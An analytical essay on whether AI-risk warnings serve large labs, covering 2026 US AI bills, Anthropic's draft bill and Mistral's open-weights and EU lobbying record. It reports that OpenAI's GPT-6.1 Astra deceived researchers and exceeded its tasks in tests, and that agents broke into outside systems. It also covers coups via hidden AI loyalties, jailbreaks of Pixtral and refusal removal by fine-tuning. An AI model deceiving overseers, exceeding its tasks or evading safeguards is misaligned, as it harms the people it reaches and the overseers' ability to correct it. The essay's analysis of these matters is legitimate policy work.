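The main House bill in the summer of 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Its requirements, including independent audits and incident reports, vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of its sponsors said it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. Most of it would not apply to a start-up. Large companies stood to gain a single national standard in place of many state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft would have overridden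 state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

Then in October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Since Anthropic is one of the two companies Mensch accuses most often, this is about as direct a test of his charge as one could hope for. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, picked out the parts that alarmed safety advocates:

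- Outside evaluators would assess the companies, but they would need no licence and could certify themselves. One critic expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The Commerce Department could not block a dangerous model itself. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement and would have to consider the harm to the developer.
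- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, and it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so tightening the rules would take another act of Congress.

The threshold for blocking a model was also high. According to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter relaying Politico's report, it was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

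Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on security and on the automation of AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated ideas the company had advocated for months and did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but was not persuaded by it. Cimino also said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

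This is good evidence that Anthropic looks after its own interests when it writes law, but poor evidence for the mechanism Mensch describes. The bill's evaluators certify themselves, which makes them cheap, and its regulator has to win in court, which makes it weak, so a smaller rival would have little to fear. The bill would instead hurt state lawmakers and anyone who wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic had also endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, a law whose heavier duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A year later, awkwardly for Anthropic, it was circulating a draft that would override that law. Neither position fits well with the theory that it wants to burden small competitors.

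*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals in Congress as of early December. A revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. None of the three overrides stronger state laws.

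Between June and December, as talk of extreme risk increased, the bills mostly became tougher on the large companies. If such talk mainly served those companies, one would expect the bills to have become friendlier to them. The override of state laws also disappeared from the main proposals in the months when the warnings peaked. Other things changed during this period, including the Democrats' victory in the November elections, so the warnings may not have caused these shifts.

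Of the proposals, MONITOR's licensing best fits Mensch's fear, because approval takes lawyers, test results and time, and a large company can spread those costs over far more revenue. The senator who proposed it has also made other proposals that the industry has little reason to like. Large companies may still adapt comfortably to a licensing system once it exists, which is often how regulatory capture happens.

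### Motives, pauses and the 2026 incidents

A commercial motive for the warnings is easy to find. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and a slowdown that everyone joins would preserve the leading company's advantage. Mensch has allies on this point who don't compete with OpenAI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's council of science advisers, told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", and a senior Pentagon official spoke of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering, Constantin reports. Sacks is almost certainly right, because companies do very little purely out of altruism, but his claim is much weaker than Mensch's claim that the warnings are a deliberate diversion.

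People who don't believe their own warnings should be reluctant to pay for them. Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 are relevant.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would do without human help. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, which is some evidence that it was not a publicity stunt. *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) reports that the company told CTV News the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

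The cancellation probably did OpenAI little harm. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version, about seven weeks later, on 17 November. Customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for an upgrade than if the planned October launch had gone ahead. The episode can also be read as ordinary quality control, since few businesses would pay for an assistant that lies to them and opens applications without permission. That reading gives Mensch's claim little support, because a model that deceives its makers is an early version of what the people he criticises are warning about.

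Anthropic's decision is harder to explain by ordinary product concerns. On 30 November Amodei announced, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Delaying alone gives rivals, including Mistral, time to catch up. But smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic made a real but small sacrifice, which is consistent with either believing its warnings while being determined not to fall behind, or accepting a moderate loss to gain credibility. These decisions make a pure bluff less likely, but they can't show that the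 leaders are as afraid as their speeches suggest.

Mensch's charge of negligence has stronger support than his charge of diversion. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents and the three Anthropic tests that reached outside organisations' systems support it. The research firm Transluce later reported attempts by AI agents to break into a Canadian government website. It said the tactics resembled activity it had attributed to OpenAI, but it was not confident that OpenAI was responsible this time. Canada said there was no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

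Anthropic's tests reached strangers' computers three times, which shows that the company did not contain them properly. It doesn't show that the safety debate is a "cover" for negligence. Anthropic described the three cases itself, and public talk about dangerous agents tends to make journalists and regulators ask about incidents, so a company that wanted to hide carelessness would have reason to avoid the subject. The strongest evidence on Mensch's side is that the signatories of the ARI letter also accused AI companies of not being "fully transparent" about incidents with unreleased models. But some of those signatories fear extinction and regard the negligence as part of the danger.

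### How concentrated AI is

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend roughly $740 billion this year on data centres, equipment and other capital goods, which is roughly 200 times Mistral's round. Fortune's October figures are about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

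The comparison is a little unfair because a company may spend a single funding round over several years, on salaries as well as chips. The $740 billion is one year's investment by four companies, and it includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Much of the computing capacity will go to customers, who can include the four companies' competitors. Still, no reasonable adjustment would close a gap of this size, and Mensch's hope of catching up within months seems to depend on getting far more out of each euro.

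Computing capacity also appears to be concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in a dataset they had built with Epoch AI rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share belonging to governments and universities shrank. The United States had about 75% and China about 15%, which left little for Europe. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total and is now more than a year old, so the exact percentages deserve caution.

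These numbers support Mensch's general worry. But if concentration means owning the computers, they fit less well with his remark that the tools are in the hands of the people who talk about extreme risks. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the loudest in warning of those risks, have rented most of their computing power from larger companies, and neither is among the four big spenders. Meta, which is one of the four, for years employed Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about existential risk.

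Ownership of machines is also only a proxy for what Mensch said he feared, which was influence over how people think and vote. A better measure would be how many people get their information from a few assistants, and how far those assistants change their minds. Bengio mentions an experiment at the Swiss university EPFL in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people when it had personal information about the person it was addressing. This makes Mensch's worry plausible, but it doesn't show that any company has used its assistant to sway an election.

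### Concentration as a catastrophic risk

Many people who worry about catastrophe don't share Mensch's view that extinction and the power of AI companies are competing concerns, because they see concentrated power as one way a catastrophe could happen.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, makes the most direct case that AI could help a small group seize power. Someone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need them. The paper describes three routes to this. A head of state or chief executive could deploy AI workers loyal only to him, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others then use, or a small group could have exclusive access to capabilities useful for a coup, such as planning or cyberattack. The suggested remedies include audits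 for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of the most powerful capabilities. Much of this would appeal to Mensch, but the argument needs AI systems capable enough to replace an army or a civil service, so it only works if one takes the forecasts he derides fairly seriously.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to look after human interests. No one has to plan this. Companies may replace workers, and states may come to rely on taxing AI instead of wages, just to keep up with competitors. Humans could permanently lose control as a result, which the usual definition of existential risk covers.

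Kulveit's argument fits Mensch's position less well than Davidson's does. In Kulveit's account, competition drives gradual disempowerment, so a market with fifty AI suppliers could have the same outcome as a market with two. Breaking up the oligopoly would reduce the risks of coups and of control over information, but it might have no effect on gradual disempowerment or even speed it up.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI systems could worsen other existential risks. For instance, an electorate that can't agree on basic facts would struggle to handle a pandemic or an arms race. On this view, Mensch's concern about manipulated voters is part of the study of existential risk.

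People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it draws attention away from harms to human rights that are already happening. He replies that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of efforts against child labour. He says both camps want governments to protect the public from AI companies, so they ought to be allies, and that their quarrels mostly help those who want no regulation.

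The analogy is imperfect because climate change and child labour usually involve different laws and different experts, while extinction and algorithmic bias may compete for space in the same AI bill. A legislator who has agreed to one set of audits may feel that she has dealt with AI. His point about alliances has held up better, since many consumer groups signed the September letter alongside the organisations that fear extinction.

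### Where the remedies conflict

Agreeing that both dangers are real doesn't settle what to do, because some measures against one would make the other worse. Licensing is the clearest example. To prevent a loss of control, it makes sense to have few developers, supervise each closely, and require permission before any model is released. This is nearly the opposite of what would keep a few companies from dominating. Licensing also gives whoever controls the licensing office a say over which models the public may use. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as well as chief executives, so moving power from companies to a government wouldn't necessarily reassure them.

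A coordinated slowdown has a similar problem. It allows more time for safety research, but it also preserves the companies' current ranking unless its terms let those behind catch up. Mistral has obvious reasons to object, but the objection would be reasonable even if another company made it.

Some measures serve both purposes. Independent auditors can check for hidden loyalties as well as dangerous capabilities, and rules can exempt small developers by applying only above a certain size. But a size threshold protects the public only while dangerous models remain expensive to build. If a start-up could train one cheaply, lawmakers would have to choose between exempting it and supervising it.

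Bengio proposes to decentralise control over the most powerful systems without releasing them to everyone. Developers would have to share decisions with outside stakeholders, reveal more about what their models can do, and give trusted researchers controlled access. He thinks this could limit both abuse of power and the risk of losing control. It would be less helpful to a country that wants its own AI or a company that wants to compete, because the number of organisations able to train such systems would stay small.

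## Mistral's own record on open weights and the EU AI Act

Bengio would keep the most powerful systems out of general circulation, whereas Mensch would publish their weights. Mensch runs Mistral, which sells open models, so its record is some evidence of whether open weights spread power and whether the company would pass the tests he applies to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why open weights might help, and why they might not

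A business that rents a closed model depends on the company that runs it and on that company's government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Nobody can suspend a model that customers have already downloaded. With an open model, several hosts can compete on price, a ministry or hospital can run the model without sending its data abroad, and outside researchers can examine it without the developer's permission.

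Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw them. If Mistral finds that one of its open models is good at breaking into computers, people who want it for that purpose will already have copies. They can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further, until it mostly stops refusing the requests it was trained to refuse. A company that runs a closed model can monitor how people use it and block them, but Mistral can't do this with copies on other people's machines.

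Bengio has long supported open science and accepts that openness has done a lot of good. But in his July 2024 essay, he argues that beyond some level of ability, the risks of open-sourcing AGI outweigh the benefits, because terrorists and hostile states would get the same system as everyone else. He doubts that the many good AIs would protect us from the few bad ones, as some people argue, because an attacker can prepare in secret and needs only one weakness, while defenders have to cover them all. He also thinks the head of one company shouldn't make such an irreversible decision alone.

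Mensch doesn't believe in AGI, so this argument has little force for him. His case for open weights therefore depends partly on his forecast. Publishing models has little downside if they are never going to be very dangerous, and it limits the power of the largest companies. But if they do become very dangerous, it's a serious problem that nobody can take them back.

### What Mistral has opened and what it has kept closed

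These are Mistral's main releases. The list leaves out many smaller models.

| Model | Released | Can the public download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Yes, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Yes, but commercial use needs a separate licence |
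| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2026 | Yes, under a modified MIT licence |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Yes, but companies that sell model hosting need a separate licence |

When Mensch praised open models to the New York Times in April 2024, Mistral's best model was closed. He had explained that sales of commercial models would pay for research and that Mistral would keep both open and commercial models. This is a reasonable way to run a start-up, but it means that Mistral withheld its best work when it needed the money, much as its American competitors do. Its record has improved since then, and its last two flagship models have been open.

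Mistral released Large 4 on 6 October 2026 as a preview, available to customers only through its own servers. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the weights would follow on 27 October, after three weeks of testing, and that selected developers, security firms and government agencies would meanwhile get a version with fewer restrictions. The weights came out two days late, on 29 October, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

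The new licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, except that companies selling access to AI models as a service need Mistral's permission for any commercial use. Customers can run Large 4 themselves, but they can't buy it from a rival host unless Mistral agrees. eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* (2025) noted that the whole Mistral 3 family, including Large 3, came under Apache 2.0, which has no such restriction. KIberblick points out that the exception also restricts European hosting companies, which Mensch's argument for sovereignty ought to favour.

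Self-hosting is expensive. The standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, so a customer who stops depending on OpenAI still depends on Nvidia. Large 4 also isn't the best open model. KIberblick reports that it scores 26 on one independent index of overall ability, against 32 for two Chinese open models and 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Buyers therefore have several open models to choose from, which supports the general case for open weights but makes Mistral less essential to that case than Mensch's speeches suggest.

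Outsiders can inspect only part of what Mistral makes. The European Open Source AI Index found no published training data or training code for Large 3. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scored the company zero on disclosure of how it acquires data, and quotes its help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." With the weights alone, researchers can test how a model behaves, but they can't easily find out whether someone tampered with its training data. An open model could therefore also have the kind of hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

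### Lobbying on the AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 regulated AI systems according to how they were used, with strict rules for systems that screened job applicants and almost none for spam filters. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted rules for the underlying models as well, and by the autumn of 2023 this had become one of the hardest points in the negotiations.

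Mensch set out his position in a long post on X that November. He accepted binding law on product safety and wrote that voluntary commitments were worth little, but he thought the law should cover only products. He compared a base model to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though people can write malware in it. He argued that if application makers had to meet strict rules, they would demand safer models from their suppliers. He also objected to heavier rules for the most capable models, because established companies could afford the lawyers and newcomers could not.

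The last point is fair, but the comparison with C is weaker. Someone who wants to write malware in C has to know how, whereas a capable model can provide much of the knowledge. Rules for applications would also not cover a criminal who downloads a model and uses it directly, because no application maker is involved.

Within days, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that made the same distinction between a technology and its uses. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the developers of base models. Developers would publish descriptions of their models and would at first face no sanctions. In one respect this was even gentler than what Mensch had asked for, since he had just dismissed voluntary promises.

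It is unclear how much Mistral influenced the paper, and no public document shows that it wrote the governments' position. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and held shares in it. He warned publicly that the Act could kill the company, and he and Mensch both sat on the committee the French government had set up that September to advise it on generative AI. France also had its own reasons to want a national AI company, and Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha, to protect. Still, a company with a financial interest had a former minister arguing for rules that would suit it, which Mensch would probably have called regulatory capture if OpenAI had done it in Washington.

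Mistral didn't get what it wanted, because the agreement of December 2023 kept two tiers of rules for models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, though open models are exempt from some of the documentation. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce serious dangers, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Open models in this tier do not get the exemption.

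On 26 February 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft invested €15 million and would offer the new, closed Mistral Large on its cloud service. Several members of Parliament were furious. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, said that the talk of European champions looked like a front for American lobbying and that regulators had been tricked. She had good reason to be annoyed, but the deal is poor evidence that Microsoft was behind Mistral's campaign. The investment was under 1% of Mistral's roughly €2 billion valuation two months earlier, and Mistral had plenty of its own reasons to oppose the rules. Britain's competition authority reviewed the partnership and decided it had no grounds for a merger investigation.

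### From the call for a pause to the present timetable

In early July 2025, Mensch and the heads of more than 40 other European companies asked the EU to pause the Act for two years, including both its duties for general-purpose models and its rules for high-risk applications. The Commission refused the next day. A week later it published a code of practice that developers could sign to show they were complying with the duties for models, and Mistral promptly said it would sign. Mistral was more cooperative here than two much larger companies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

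The call for a pause is harder to reconcile with what Mensch wrote in 2023. He argued then that Europe should regulate applications and leave models alone, but he was now asking to delay the rules for applications too. The companies' practical complaint was that the technical standards they needed to comply weren't ready. In a policy playbook with a foreword by Mensch, Mistral proposes a general principle that new rules should wait until standards and guidelines exist. It also asks the EU to merge overlapping reporting duties and define the thresholds for systemic risk, which would help small companies as well as Mistral.

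The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that they would become enforceable in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. Most of the rules for high-risk applications were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, would postpone them to as late as December 2027. The EU is therefore already enforcing the rules Mensch opposed, while the ones he said he favoured are behind schedule.

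The data summaries suggest that binding rules can get information out of Mistral that voluntary schemes did not. The company updated its summary for one small model on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an evaluation by an AI accountability research group, checked the summary on 4 August and gave it a transparency score of about 85 out of 100.

### Whether Large 4 counts as a systemic risk

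The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. The 6 reflects about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only some of them for any given token, and only those count here. KIberblick gives the number as 49 billion, or 52 billion with the layers that convert text into numbers and back. With 52 billion, the model crosses the line at

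10^25 ÷ (6 × 52 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^13 tokens

or about 32 trillion. With 49 billion it would take about 34 trillion. Both figures are within the normal range for large open models, since DeepSeek reported about 15 trillion tokens for its V3 model and Alibaba about 36 trillion for Qwen3. Mistral does not appear to have published a token count for Large 4, and at the end of October its detailed technical report was still to come.

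Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained the model for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Nvidia rates each chip at roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. At full speed, 4,000 chips would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, but Mistral would have had to use less than a fifth of that capacity to stay under the threshold. It probably went over, although the chips may have spent some of the two months on other work.

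A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to notify the Commission, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Large 4 may not be Mistral's first model above the threshold, since Lexis+ cites an Epoch AI estimate that puts Large 2 above it. Mistral's legal site lists Large 3 as a general-purpose AI model and doesn't mention systemic risk, though the site may not be meant to show which models pose such a risk.

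In 2023 Mensch feared that a threshold would divide the giants from everyone else. By May 2026 more than 30 models were above it, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site. Bertuzzi called the threshold outdated for this reason. If Mistral now belongs to the upper tier, that is because it can afford to train models of a size that only a few companies could manage three years ago. It has just raised €3 billion, so it can pay for the legal work the extra duties require.

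### Outside checks of Mistral's safety practice

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Mistral and most of the other leading developers signed voluntary commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks, and Mistral is not among them. The Future of Life Institute had still found no framework from Mistral when it stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

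This is the clearest mark against Mistral, because it made the promise itself and anyone can see that it missed the deadline, whatever they think of the institute's views. It may have given the Commission a framework privately, as the EU code requires for models with systemic risk. But it had promised to publish one, and Mensch had written six months before Seoul that voluntary commitments were worth little.

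Independent ratings have been poor as well. SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded six companies in October 2024 on how they looked for flaws in their models, anticipated threats and reduced risks. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reports that Mistral and Meta were "very weak" and that only xAI did worse. For its next round, in July 2025, SaferAI applied 65 criteria to the risk management frameworks companies had published, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes, but Mistral had none to assess.

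Mistral first appeared in the Future of Life Institute's index in July 2026 and came last of nine companies, with 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came first with a C+. Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. Mistral got an F in five of the six categories and a D- in the sixth, information sharing.

The index's graders can't easily tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, which counts against companies like Mistral, which did not answer the institute's survey. They also marked Mistral down partly because its leaders dismiss extreme risks, and anyone who thinks Mensch is right about those risks will discount that part of the grade. But the index also found that Mistral performed badly on safety benchmarks, and those results don't depend on Mensch's views.

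Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index didn't suit its way of developing models. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that businesses using open models can add the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky to let a few firms decide safety questions in private for the whole world. It presented open models, which outsiders can examine, as the safeguard against that power.

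This is a good reason not to expect Mistral to control every use of its models. But it doesn't explain the missing framework, because a company can test a model for dangerous abilities before it publishes the weights, and arguably has more reason to, since it can't take them back. Openness doesn't explain Mistral's last place either, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish weights and scored higher.

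In May 2025, Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells AI security products, published tests of two of Mistral's Pixtral models, which handle images as well as text. It reported that, when given prompts designed to get around their safeguards, the Pixtral models produced harmful material far more often than leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including material on child sexual exploitation and on chemical and biological weapons. Enkrypt stands to gain from alarming results, and the exact ratios depend on the prompts it chose, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such large differences. Mistral replied that it had zero tolerance on child safety and would examine the report.

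An older Mistral model did better on another test. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives it an overall rating of "Very Good" on a French-language safety benchmark. But the model ran with an extra filter on its answers, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out.

Mistral's newest figures, which it measured itself, come from its announcement of the Large 4 weights. It says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, up from about 95% for the preview and more than any other open model it measured. That is a strength of the model as shipped, but the figure doesn't measure how many requests the model would refuse after someone retrained it to comply.

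According to KIberblick, Mistral also acknowledged that since the preview it had seen signs that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems. It plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. Customers who use Mistral's servers will get the improvements automatically, but those who run the weights themselves will have to install a new version, which an attacker has no reason to do. In May 2024, Mensch said he saw no risk at all in open-sourcing models.
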